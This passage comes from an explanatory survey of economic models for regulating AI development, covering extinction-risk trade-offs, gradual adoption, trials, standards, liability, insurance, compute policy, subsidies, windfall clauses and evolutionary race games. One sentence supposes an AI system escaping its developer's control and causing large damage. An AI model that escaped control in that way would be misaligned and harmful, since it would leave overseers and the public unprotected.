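Unlike Gan's common rule, social welfare includes everyone's gains as well as losses, so a regulator who cares about it would not simply minimise risk. In the pre-emption example, a planner who counted the public's losses would deploy only a system worth at least 312.5, but that example assumes the public gains nothing from success. If success were worth 300 to the public and waiting would not make the system safer, the planner's threshold would fall to 12.5, the same as the racing firms' threshold.

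Most economic models of this choice include no rival firms, so they show what a regulator should aim for, not how competing developers would behave. The models also assume that the regulator wants to maximise welfare.

### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by a proportion g for good, but brings a probability δ of human extinction. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Society should keep using AI as long as

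δv < g.

Population size and the discount rate cancel out, because the gain and the loss fall on the same people over the same future. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. If g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent, the loss from the first year of AI is equivalent to 6 percent of consumption, and the gain is 10 percent. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and v rises. Society should stop when v reaches 10, because the loss then equals the gain.

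How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and v rises slowly. It reaches 10 after 40 years, when people consume 55 times as much as today and the cumulative probability of extinction is 33 percent.

Jones also tries stronger diminishing returns to consumption, measured by a coefficient γ that is 1 for logarithmic utility. With γ = 2, a year's welfare is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. Welfare is 6 now and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Society should then stop after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4 percent risk of extinction. With γ = 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, having accepted a 2 percent risk.

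If δ were 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the first year would bring a loss of 12 percent and a gain of 10 percent, so society should not start at all, even under logarithmic utility. Jones made up both values to show how sensitive the answer is to δ.

In a second version, society decides once whether to adopt AI, and the whole risk of extinction comes at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the highest risk that society should accept.

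| Diminishing returns | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, infinite wealth justifies hardly more risk than 10 percent growth does. Longer lives justify far more risk, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. A regulator with these preferences would care more about whether AI could cure people's diseases than about how rich it could make them.

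γ is hard to settle from data. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of growth and extinction risk, tries values from 0.7 to 2 to cover the reasonable estimates in the empirical literature, but urges caution because few economists have applied this kind of utility function to extinction. The table compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, but Jones notes that waiting may be better if the risk can still fall, so a risk below the cutoff is not in itself a reason to go ahead.

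### What a lower risk is worth

Society could pay to make AI safer instead of forgoing it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

How much to spend also depends on how far spending reduces the risk. In the baseline case, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1 percent, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. If the initial risk is 0.5 percent instead, the best policy is to spend 8.3 percent. For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the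 Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile, even if future generations are given no weight. The exceptions are cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. He assumes how effective spending is, as Gan does, so the case for substantial spending is stronger than the case for any particular amount.

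### Why adoption should be gradual

A regulator may also learn about the danger over time. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may have disastrous uses. In the paper's numerical example, the probability that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming, and after 20 such years it is 8.4 percent. If the disaster does happen, each sector using the technology has a 50 percent chance of being unable to switch back, in which case the damage continues.

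Suppose the new technology improves by 0.6 percentage points a year more than the old one. By year 20 it produces 12.7 percent more output. By the paper's formulas, the chance that a disaster strikes that year and traps a given sector is 0.21 percent. In the least dangerous sector, the damage would cancel all the output, a loss worth 50 years of the old technology's output at that date. The expected loss is 10.5 percent of a year's output, less than the gain, so this sector should already have switched. In a sector with twice as much damage, the expected loss is 27 percent, and it should wait until about year 29. Adoption should start slowly and then speed up, until the whole economy has switched after about 40 years.

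Private firms switch too early because they count only the damage to themselves. In one illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman set private damage at the square root of social damage, with both measured as multiples of the sector's output. If social damage is four times output, the firm counts damage of only twice output. It then switches in about year 29, but waiting until about year 40 would be best for society.

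Firms in different sectors may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A uniform tax across sectors would delay adoption by the platforms, but they would still adopt before sectors where firms expect more damage to themselves. Banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date could change that order.

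Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that a more promising technology can be worth adopting more slowly. If it improves by 1.8 percentage points a year more than the old one, instead of 0.6, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement increases the potential damage, and it makes the distant future so valuable that a delay of a few years loses little by comparison. In Jones's model, by contrast, faster growth justifies more risk, because extinction is equally bad however quickly the AI improves. Acemoglu and Lensman's result also reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, so there a more promising technology should be adopted faster.

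### Learning by waiting or by using

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2025) replies in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that the case for delay depends on this assumption. If people discover harms only by using AI, faster adoption reveals them sooner, which strengthens the case for speed, especially if society can reverse the adoption.

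An example with invented numbers shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a product has a 30 percent chance of being harmful. It increases social welfare by 10 a year if it is harmless and reduces it by 30 a year if it is harmful, so releasing it reduces welfare by 2 a year on average.

- If laboratory tests will settle the question within a year, the regulator should wait, since an immediate release loses 2 in the first year and gains nothing later.
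- If only a year of real use can settle it, and the regulator can withdraw the product, it should allow the release. Society loses 2 in the first year and then gains 7 a year on average.
- If nobody can withdraw the product, the expected loss of 2 continues every year, and the regulator should keep it off the market.

The disagreement is therefore largely about facts, which differ from one harm to another. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. Learning from deployment would not help with extinction, since nobody could use the lesson. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, an article for a general audience, Gans (2024) accepts that some consequences of AI will probably be hard to reverse and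 proposes small-scale experiments rather than a pause or unlimited release. Acemoglu and Lensman also acknowledge that early use might speed up learning, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first.

### When the developer is more optimistic than the regulator

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), the regulator's main instrument is a limited trial. The paper models a single developer that thinks harm is less likely than the regulator does. A Pigouvian tax, the textbook remedy for an externality, charges the developer for the harm it does to others. It works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk.

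Suppose customers will pay 50 for a product that might cause 1,000 of harm to other people. The regulator thinks the probability of harm is 10 percent, so it expects 100 of harm and does not want the product released. The developer thinks the probability is 2 percent. If it must pay for any harm that occurs, it expects to pay 20, so it releases the product.

The regulator could instead charge 100 in advance, based on its own estimate, which would stop this release. But the problem returns when the developer can run a trial. An optimistic developer expects the trial to go well and lead to a profitable release, so it values the trial more and runs it on more people than the regulator would like. To correct this, the tax has to depend on how optimistic the developer is. The regulator can't observe that, and if it asked, the developer would pretend to be more pessimistic to pay less.

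Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a rule with two stages:

1. The regulator allows full release if it expects the benefits to exceed the harm. Otherwise it limits the product to a set number of test users.
2. After seeing the results, it either approves a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the product.

The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator and so uses its full quota of test users. The rule also works when the developer could not pay for a large disaster. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a voluntary example of such a trial.

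Taxes fail in this model only if they are proportional to sales. A tax that confiscated the revenue of any developer that departed from the quota would work just as well, but it would in effect be a quota. The result also depends on measuring welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so if the optimistic developer is right, the rule holds back a safe product.

A more serious limitation for frontier AI is that harm in the model is proportional to the number of users, which makes a small trial fairly safe. A system that could escape its developer's control might do as much damage with a hundred users as with a hundred million. If a release is irreversible, the regulator cannot act on what it learns from a trial, so the best rule is to approve products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest.

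### Whose welfare, and how far ahead

The regulators in these models maximise different measures of welfare. Guerreiro and colleagues add the developer's profit to the welfare of households in one country. Acemoglu and Lensman use a single representative household that is indifferent to risk and discounts the future at 4 percent a year. Jones counts future generations in his first paper but leaves them out of his main estimates in the second.

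Such differences can lead two regulators to opposite decisions about an AI that would make consumption infinite at once but carries a 5 percent risk of extinction. Suppose both use γ = 2, place the same value on life today and expect 2 percent growth without AI. After allowing for births and deaths, one discounts future welfare at 2 percent a year and the other at 0.55 percent. By Jones's calculations, the first accepts a risk of up to 7.1 percent and approves the AI. The second accepts at most 3.1 percent and refuses.

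With γ = 2, even infinite consumption raises a year's welfare only from 6 to 7, a gain of one seventh of the final level. Ordinary growth alone would provide half of that gain for the first regulator and 78 percent for the second, who gives more weight to the distant future, when people will be rich with or without AI. AI can therefore add at most half of a seventh, or 7.1 percent, for the first regulator and 22 percent of a seventh, or 3.1 percent, for the second.

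Concern for the future can also favour taking more risk. If the same AI also halved the death rate, the impatient regulator would accept a risk of up to 30 percent and the patient one up to 91 percent. At a risk of 50 percent, the patient regulator would now approve the AI and the impatient one would refuse it. Longer lives benefit every later generation, and the patient regulator gives those generations more weight.

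Many people would reject a calculation that leads to this answer. Jones points out that his planner treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse would accept less risk. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that a democratic government cannot base its policy on giving full weight to everyone who might ever live, because it would then have to reduce the risk of extinction even if this required extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, which agrees with Jones's second paper.

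Foreign residents raise a similar problem. In Jones's first model, with γ = 2, 10 percent growth and a 2 percent annual risk, the average American should refuse, because v is 6 and the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 12 percent of consumption. Someone who consumes half as much should accept, because v is 2.5 and the equivalent loss is 5 percent. A regulator who gave weight to people in poorer countries might allow more risk than one who counted only Americans, provided that those people shared in the growth.

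If countries shared only the danger, the conclusion would be the opposite. Suppose an AI system brings a country benefits of 10 and causes expected harm of 4 at home and 8 abroad. A regulator who counts only its own residents would approve the system, but one who counts everyone would refuse it because the total expected harm is 12. Guerreiro and colleagues model only one country, but they say international cooperation is essential when harm crosses borders.

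## Standards, liability and subsidies when firms compete

Once a regulator has decided how much risk to accept, it has to keep firms within that limit, and the firms will respond both to its rules and to each other. The regulator can require a minimum level of safety, charge firms for the harm they cause, change the price of computing power, or reduce what the winner of the race keeps. Each policy can work in the models, but some do harm if the regulator applies them too weakly or to only one firm.

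### A minimum standard for one firm

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a supply chain instead of a race. A developer builds a general-purpose model with some level of safety. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. The two firms share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each additional unit of safety costs more than the last.

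Suppose a product with a safety of 1 brings in revenue of 1, and two firms split the revenue equally. Each firm adds 0.25 of safety, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The finished product has a safety of 0.50, and each firm earns 0.1875 after costs.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which it already exceeds. The developer can then do no safety work and leave the specialist to add the full 0.49. That costs the specialist 0.240, slightly less than its 0.245 share of the revenue, so it stays in business. The developer also gets 0.245, at no cost, and safety falls to 0.49.

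A lower standard can reduce safety more. With an equal split, the developer stops contributing once the standard exceeds 0.375, so a standard of 0.38 cuts safety from 0.50 to 0.38. A standard above 0.50 raises safety, but the developer contributes only enough to keep the specialist from quitting, and the specialist earns nothing.

Laufer and his co-authors prove that whenever each firm in this game gets a share of the revenue, some weak standard for the specialist backfires. They also give an example with three specialists in different markets, where a standard for the specialists alone lowers safety in two of the markets and in total.

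### Standards for both firms

If the regulator also requires the developer to reach 0.5 and raises the standard for the finished product to 1, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875.

The firms could not have reached this outcome through promises alone. If the developer kept its promise and reached 0.5, the specialist would earn the most, 0.3125, by adding only 0.25, which would leave the developer with 0.125. A developer that expects this will not do the extra work. The standard makes the specialist's promise credible, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may be why some companies openly call for regulation.

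A merged company would choose the same levels of safety, so these standards reach the joint-profit benchmark. A regulator that counted harm to the public might want more safety. In this example, it could raise the standards as high as 0.75 for the developer and 1.5 for the finished product without leaving either firm worse off than with no rule.

The model assumes that customers pay more for a safer product and that the regulator can measure safety. Askell and colleagues doubted both assumptions for frontier AI. The model's supply chain also has no rival developers, so the model doesn't show what a standard would do in a race.

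Armstrong and colleagues' race model can fill that gap. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent. If a rule requires both firms to choose a safety level of at least 0.5, the leader can choose 0.7 and still win, because the follower would have to break the rule to overtake it. The probability of catastrophe then falls to 30 percent.

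A safety standard of 0.3 that binds only the leader raises the probability of catastrophe to 90 percent, because the follower can then win with a safety level just under 0.1. A standard of 0.5 for the leader alone lowers the probability to 70 percent, but the less careful firm still wins. A weak rule that binds only one firm can therefore backfire between rivals, as it can along a supply chain.

### How much a firm should pay for harm

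A standard requires the regulator to decide in advance how safe a product must be. Liability leaves that decision to the firm and makes it pay if the product causes harm. Choi and colleagues derive the payment that would lead a single firm to release a product exactly when release would be best for society.

Let p be the probability that the product is unsafe. A safe product brings the firm a profit B and gives consumers a surplus C, the benefit they get beyond the price they pay. An unsafe product causes harm D, of which the firm pays L. The firm gains on average from a release if

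(1 − p)B > pL,

and society gains if

(1 − p)(B + C) > pD.

The two conditions agree at every level of risk if L/B = D/(B + C). This is the same as

(D − L)/L = C/B,

so the ratio of uncompensated harm to liability must equal the ratio of consumer surplus to profit. The firm then bears the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefit.

Suppose profit is 2, consumer surplus is 6 and harm is 100. The firm receives a quarter of the total benefit, so its liability should be 25, a quarter of the harm, leaving 75 uncompensated. Both the firm and society then gain from a release if the risk is below 7.4 percent.

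If the firm had to pay for the full harm of 100, it would release the product only at risks below 2 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, a release would gain society 2.6 on average but lose the firm 3.1, so the firm would not release. The textbook rule of charging a firm for the full harm works only if the firm also collects the full benefit. A government could apply that rule if it also paid the firm 6 whenever the product proved safe.

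The regulator therefore has to estimate what consumers would gain from a product they have not yet used. If their surplus were 18 instead of 6, the right liability would fall from 25 to 10.

### Why the race continues

When two firms compete, the same liability aligns their joint profit with social welfare, but it does not make each firm maximise joint profit. Suppose the risk is 8 percent, testing is perfect and the firms' technologies are identical. Suppose also that a firm that releases first keeps 70 percent of the market in the second period. The table gives one firm's expected earnings over both periods when liability is 25.

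| Both wait | Releases alone | Waits while rival releases | Both release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 1.13 | 0.55 | 0.84 |

An early release loses a firm 0.16 on average in the first period, but the head start is worth 0.37 in the second, so each firm releases early whatever the other does. Both end up worse off than if both had waited, and society loses 0.64.

A higher liability could offset the head start. By the same formulas, once liability exceeds 27.6, each firm will wait if it expects its rival to wait. Above 32.2, each will wait whatever it expects its rival to do. But the regulator would also need to know how much the head start is worth. It could not apply the same liability to every market, because a monopolist has no rival to pre-empt and would become too cautious.

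Choi and colleagues instead leave liability at the level that aligns joint profit with welfare. If the government cannot do enough to weaken the first-mover advantage or diversify the technologies, they suggest regulating releases directly.

### Firms that cannot pay

Liability has a more basic weakness when a firm has less money than it would owe. If the firm in the example has assets of only 10, a liability of 25 affects it no more than a liability of 10, so it will release the product at any risk up to 16.7 percent. If it releases at a risk of 10 percent, it gains 0.8 on average, while society loses 2.8.

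The gap between the risk a firm would accept and the risk society would accept grows with the size of the catastrophe. If the harm were 10,000, society would accept a release only at risks below 0.08 percent, but the firm would still accept risks of up to 16.7 percent. Liability also cannot deter a firm from risking human extinction, since no court would be left to award damages.

### Whether insurance repairs this

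One remedy is to require firms to insure against the full liability, so that they pay for the risk in advance. If the risk is 10 percent, a fair premium for cover of 25 would be 2.5. The firm expects only 1.8 in profit from the product, so it would not release the product. This remedy works even if a firm couldn't pay for the disaster itself, as long as it can afford the premium.

This works only if the insurer can tell risky firms from safe ones. Suppose half of all firms have a 10 percent risk and half have a 2 percent risk. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges every firm 1.5, enough to cover its average losses. A risky firm could cut its risk to 2 percent by spending 0.5 on safety. The table shows what that firm would earn on average after paying for safety and insurance.

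| | No extra safety | Spends 0.5 on safety |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, assets of 10 | 0.80 | 1.26 |
| Premium based on its own risk | −0.70 | 0.96 |
| Same premium for every firm | 0.30 | −0.04 |

If the firm's premium depends on its own risk, it makes its product safer and releases it. If the premium is uniform, the firm releases the dangerous version, because the insurer would get most of the benefit of any safety work. That is worse than no insurance, since the uninsured firm would at least spend the 0.5 to protect its own assets. Economists use the term "moral hazard" for this weaker incentive to take care.

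Insurers can limit moral hazard by leaving part of each loss with the firm, inspecting the firm, and refusing cover unless it follows certain practices. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when such efforts outweigh the moral hazard that the cover creates. He finds that some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while others have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged firms to hide information.

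Trout sees the most promise in insuring against catastrophic accidents that harm people outside the market. Customers have less reason to punish a company for these accidents than for a faulty product, so an insurer has more carelessness to correct. He does not expect suitable cover for frontier AI to develop without government action. His proposed mandate would encourage the main developers to share one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, which its policyholders own. The mandate would apply only to catastrophic risks, and a developer could not meet it through an insurer of its own.

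Insurers may not be able to price these risks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that traditional insurers lack enough information without data from inside the models, because the systems keep changing and past claims lag behind. The developer will often know the most about a system, but it also has a reason to understate the danger. *Operational Agency* (2026) predicts that a market for AI liability insurance will mature, but notes that cyber insurers have struggled to identify which security measures reduce risk most, even with increasingly detailed questionnaires.

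Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though he says it did not fund his research. His case for insurance depends on the insurer having good information and a reason to use it. A requirement to buy insurance does not by itself give the insurer either, and competing insurers could undercut each other on price much as developers skimp on safety.

Even accurate premiums would not stop developers from racing. At a risk of 8 percent, the fair premium is 2, the same as the expected liability in the earlier example, so each firm would still release early. A single insurer could do more, because it would bear the losses of all the developers and could in effect set a common rule by imposing the same conditions on each. But it would consider only the losses it had agreed to cover, and it could run out of money in a large enough disaster.

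### Making compute cheaper or more expensive

Governments can also influence firms through the price of computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competitors who use compute to improve both the performance and the safety of a dangerous technology. If the competitors are alike, more expensive compute makes them safer if and only if performance grows faster with compute than safety does.

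Suppose that danger depends on how far performance exceeds safety, and that doubling the compute used for each raises performance by 50 percent and safety by 20 percent. If a tax leads firms to halve their use of compute for both, performance falls by a third but safety by only a sixth, so the gap narrows. If the two percentages were reversed, the tax would reduce safety more than performance, and cheaper compute would be the better policy.

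A tax on compute could therefore help or hurt, depending on how well safety work uses extra compute. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, the effect depends instead on the number of firms, because additional resources make a market safer when it has few firms and more dangerous when it has many. A regulator would need to know both factors to predict the effect of a tax.

Subsidizing one firm also has a different effect from changing the price for every firm. Jensen and his co-authors find that a large enough subsidy to a single competitor can make the probability of disaster as low as the government wishes. The race example suggests why. A subsidy that raises the leader's capability by 0.5 increases its lead from 0.2 to 0.7 and reduces the probability of catastrophe from 80 to 30 percent. A subsidy that adds 0.8 lets the leader choose full safety.

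The same subsidy can make the race more dangerous if it goes to the follower. Raising the follower's capability by 0.1 halves the lead and raises the probability of catastrophe to 90 percent. The race becomes safer than it was without the subsidy only if the subsidy adds more than 0.4, which puts the follower well ahead. This fits Jensen and colleagues' finding, which they qualify, that subsidising the more productive competitor is often better for safety.

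A government might prefer to subsidise the most safety-conscious firm, which in their model is the one that believes safety is hardest to achieve. This usually improves safety if the firm is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but often reduces safety if it is only somewhat more so. The government would therefore have to judge how large the difference is, and every firm would have a reason to exaggerate its concern. The regulator in Guerreiro and colleagues' model faces a similar problem with taxes, because it can't observe what a developer believes.

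If a large subsidy leaves one firm without serious competitors, the firm may raise prices, and consumers could lose some of the benefit of the safer technology. These models of risk do not include that harm.

### Paying for safety work

The government could instead subsidise safety work at every firm. Suppose a subsidy halves the speed that a firm gives up for each unit of safety. In the race example, the same lead of 0.2 then supports a safety level of 0.4 rather than 0.2, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 80 to 60 percent. The subsidy works like a larger lead, but without favouring one firm.

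A subsidy for safety research works better alongside a common limit on speed, because firms may offset part of the safety gain by going faster, as they do in Gan's calibrated model. The government would also need to distinguish safety research from capability research, or firms could collect the subsidy for work they would have done anyway.

### Leaving the winner with less

A regulator could also make the race less intense by reducing the value of winning. The windfall clause, a joint pledge to donate part of any extreme profits, has this effect. Bova and colleagues show that even a firm that knows it is ahead can gain from signing.

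In an example with the same lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, each firm values a donated pound at 60 percent of a pound it keeps. Without a pledge, the leader expects to earn 0.2. If both firms pledge to donate half the prize, the follower has less reason to neglect safety, so the leader can raise its own safety to 0.32, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80 to 68 percent. The donations reduce the value of winning to 0.8, but the leader's expected payoff still rises to 0.256.

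A pledge of 87 percent is enough for full safety in this example. The leader then earns 0.65, more than three times what it would earn without the pledge. It gives away most of the prize, but no longer faces an 80 percent chance of getting nothing. Bova and colleagues show that whenever any pledge would benefit the leader, the best one for it is the smallest that secures full safety.

A smaller pledge can be worse for the leader than a large one or none. Suppose the firms value a donated pound at 20 percent of a pound they keep. Pledging half the prize raises the leader's safety only to 0.24 and lowers its payoff from 0.2 to 0.144. Pledging 95 percent raises its safety to the maximum and its payoff to 0.24. Firms that start with a modest pledge and hope to strengthen it later might therefore abandon it too soon.

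The leader will also refuse to pledge if it is so far ahead that it would choose full safety anyway, because pledging would then cost it money without reducing the risk. In the example, the leader gains from a suitable pledge only if it values a donated pound at more than about 17 percent of a pound it keeps.

Firms that put no value on donations could share the prize with each other instead. If the winner had to give 45 percent of it to the loser, the leader could choose full safety and earn 0.55, and the follower would earn 0.45. But this would remove much of the firms' reason to compete. Competition authorities would probably object, since the firms might also raise prices or put less effort into their products. A windfall clause avoids payments between rivals, but it relies on firms caring where the money goes.

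### What each instrument requires

In the table below, the competition gap is the gap that a merger between the firms would close. The welfare gap is the gap between joint profit and social welfare, which would remain after a merger.

| Instrument | Gap it can close | What the regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for one firm | Neither reliably; a weak standard can widen both | The firm's safety, and how the firms outside the rule will respond |
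| Standard for every firm | Competition gap; also the welfare gap if strict enough | Each firm's safety before release |
| Liability | Welfare gap, if firms can pay; also the competition gap if it offsets the head start | Harm, profit and consumer surplus; also the value of a head start |
| Compulsory insurance | The part of the welfare gap caused by firms that cannot pay | Whether premiums follow each firm's own risk and the insurer can pay |
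| Tax or subsidy on compute | Either, but it can also widen them | How performance and safety respond to compute, and the number of firms |
| Subsidy to one firm | Competition gap, if large and well aimed | Which firm leads, by how much, and how cautious each firm is |
| Subsidy for safety work | Part of both | Which research is really about safety, and whether firms speed up |
| Windfall clause | Competition gap, if firms value the donations | The winner's profits, and whether every rival has joined |

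## Simulated populations and human players in a race game

The policies in the last section work because each firm calculates its best response to them. In evolutionary game theory, players instead follow simple strategies and tend to copy whoever is doing better, so a strategy can spread even if nobody has worked out why it works. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) used this approach in *To regulate or not* to ask when a population of AI developers would neglect safety and when a regulator should step in. In a later experiment, paid volunteers played a version of the same game.

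### Safe and unsafe rounds

Two developers race to complete W steps. In each round, a developer that chooses SAFE pays a cost c and advances one step. A developer that chooses UNSAFE pays nothing and advances s steps, where s is greater than 1. Each round, the two also share a benefit b in proportion to their speeds, such as revenue from early products. The first to finish wins a prize B, which they split if they tie.

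A developer that plays unsafe may suffer a setback that destroys everything it has earned. The probability is p if it plays unsafe in every round and p/2 if it does so in half of them. The setback hurts only that developer, so the basic game has no shared catastrophe.

Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are conditionally safe, meaning they start safe and then copy their rival's previous move.

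A player's success is its average payoff per round. From time to time, one player compares itself with another and copies the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is the other player's payoff minus its own, and β measures how strongly success attracts imitators. If β is 0.1, a player copies an equally successful one half the time, and one that earns 10 more 73 percent of the time. Players also occasionally try a strategy at random. When two strategies compete in a large population, the one more likely to take over is the one that would earn more against an opponent equally likely to use either.

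### When safe play spreads

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. Han and colleagues use a prize of 10,000 over 100 rounds, or 100 a round, against a shared benefit of 4. We can therefore ignore the smaller amounts and measure payoffs as a share of the prize per round, B/W.

Two safe developers each get half the prize over W rounds, or 0.5 a round. Two unsafe developers finish in W/s rounds, so each gets 0.5s a round, multiplied by its chance of avoiding a setback, 1 − p. An unsafe developer facing a safe one gets s(1 − p), and the safe one gets nothing. Mutual safety pays more than mutual unsafety if 0.5 > 0.5s(1 − p), or

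p > 1 − 1/s.

Safe play spreads if 0.5 + 0 > s(1 − p) + 0.5s(1 − p), or

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, these boundaries are 33 and 78 percent. The table gives one developer's payoff at four levels of risk.

| Setback risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.60 | Unsafe play |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Unsafe play |
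| 70% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.23 | Unsafe play |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.08 | Safe play |

At a risk of 90 percent, developers become safe without regulation. At 60 percent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and a rule that made everyone safe would raise each developer's payoff from 0.30 to 0.50. At 70 percent, the game is a stag hunt, but unsafe play still spreads because a safe developer gets nothing when it meets an unsafe one.

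At 20 percent, a rule enforcing safety would lower each developer's payoff from 0.60 to 0.50. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would therefore reduce social welfare, but they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to the public. Two unsafe developers together earn 0.20 more per round than two safe ones, so a social planner would still want the rule if the unsafe developers' setbacks caused the public more than 0.20 in expected harm per round.

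The conclusion also depends on measuring success per round. Two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones but get it sooner, which benefits them if another race with another prize follows. If the prize comes only once and they don't discount the future, they do better if both are safe whenever the risk is large enough to outweigh the small cost of safe development.

Adding developers makes safety harder to sustain. With five in each race, safe play spreads only when the risk exceeds 94 percent, because one unsafe developer can take the prize from all the safe ones.

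In a supplement, Han and colleagues let an unsafe developer's setback also destroy some or all of a safe rival's payoff. This leaves both boundaries for a short race unchanged, since the safe rival was already getting almost nothing. But when both developers are unsafe, each still loses only from its own setbacks. If either developer's setback ruined both, and the two risks were independent, the same reasoning implies that mutual safety would give higher payoffs above a risk of 18 percent, and safe play would spread above a risk of 71 percent. Regulation would then help at some lower risks where it is inadvisable under the original model.

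### When the prize is far away

In a very long race, the benefits from each round matter more than the prize. Han and colleagues set b at 4 and c at 1, so two safe developers each earn 1 a round after costs, and two unsafe ones each earn 2(1 − p) if nobody detects unsafe play. The unsafe pair therefore earns more than the safe pair when the risk, p, is below 50 percent.

Conditionally safe players still replace unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 25 percent. At 40 percent, the population would settle on safe play, which gives each player a payoff of 1, although unsafe play would give each player 1.2. Han and colleagues infer that a regulator should sometimes encourage risk-taking in a long race.

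This result partly reflects how the payoff formula handles a conditional player that meets an unsafe one. The conditional player copies its rival from the second round on, so it is unsafe for almost the whole race, but the formula gives it no risk of a setback. If it faced the same risk as its rival, conditional players would take over the population only when that risk was above 50 percent. Safe play also starts to yield a higher payoff at that point, so the excess caution would disappear.

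Monitoring can produce excess caution without that exemption. Suppose unsafe play has a 50 percent chance of being detected each round, and a developer who is caught loses its share of that round's benefit. Always-safe players then take over at any level of setback risk, even though developers would gain more if they all played unsafe when the risk is below 33 percent. As in the short race, this is too much safety only if the public bears none of the harm.

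### Sanctions, rewards and pledges

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) let safe players respond to their rivals. A punisher slows down an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, but also slows itself down. If the punishment slows both players enough that neither can finish, punishers have the advantage over unsafe players at every level of risk where mutual safety has a higher payoff than mutual unsafe play.

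Weaker punishment also reduces unsafe play at these risks. But when punishment takes little from the punisher and is very effective, it also suppresses unsafe play at low risks, where the developers would earn more without punishment.

Safe players can instead reward each other with extra speed. In the example with s = 1.5, suppose a reward raises a safe rival's speed by 3 and lowers the giver's by 1.5. Players who give rewards can then take over from unsafe ones at risks above 44 percent, while ordinary safe players can do so only above 78 percent. Rewarders stay rare, however, because ordinary safe players accept rewards without giving any. Rewarders mainly help a population move from unsafe to safe play.

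Punishment usually works better than rewards where developers need a push towards safety, but rewards do not suppress unsafe play when the risk is low. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when the risk is unknown and punishment when it is clearly high. In this model, rival developers reward and punish each other. A government could fine unsafe firms without slowing down safe ones, so the comparison may not hold for public regulation.

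*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models another way to avoid punishing too widely. Developers can either make a binding agreement to act safely or carry on independently, and only those who break an agreement face sanctions. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, compares this with sanctions on all unsafe developers. Both approaches reduce unsafe behaviour where developers benefit more from mutual safety, but only sanctions tied to agreements leave developers free to take risks that benefit them.

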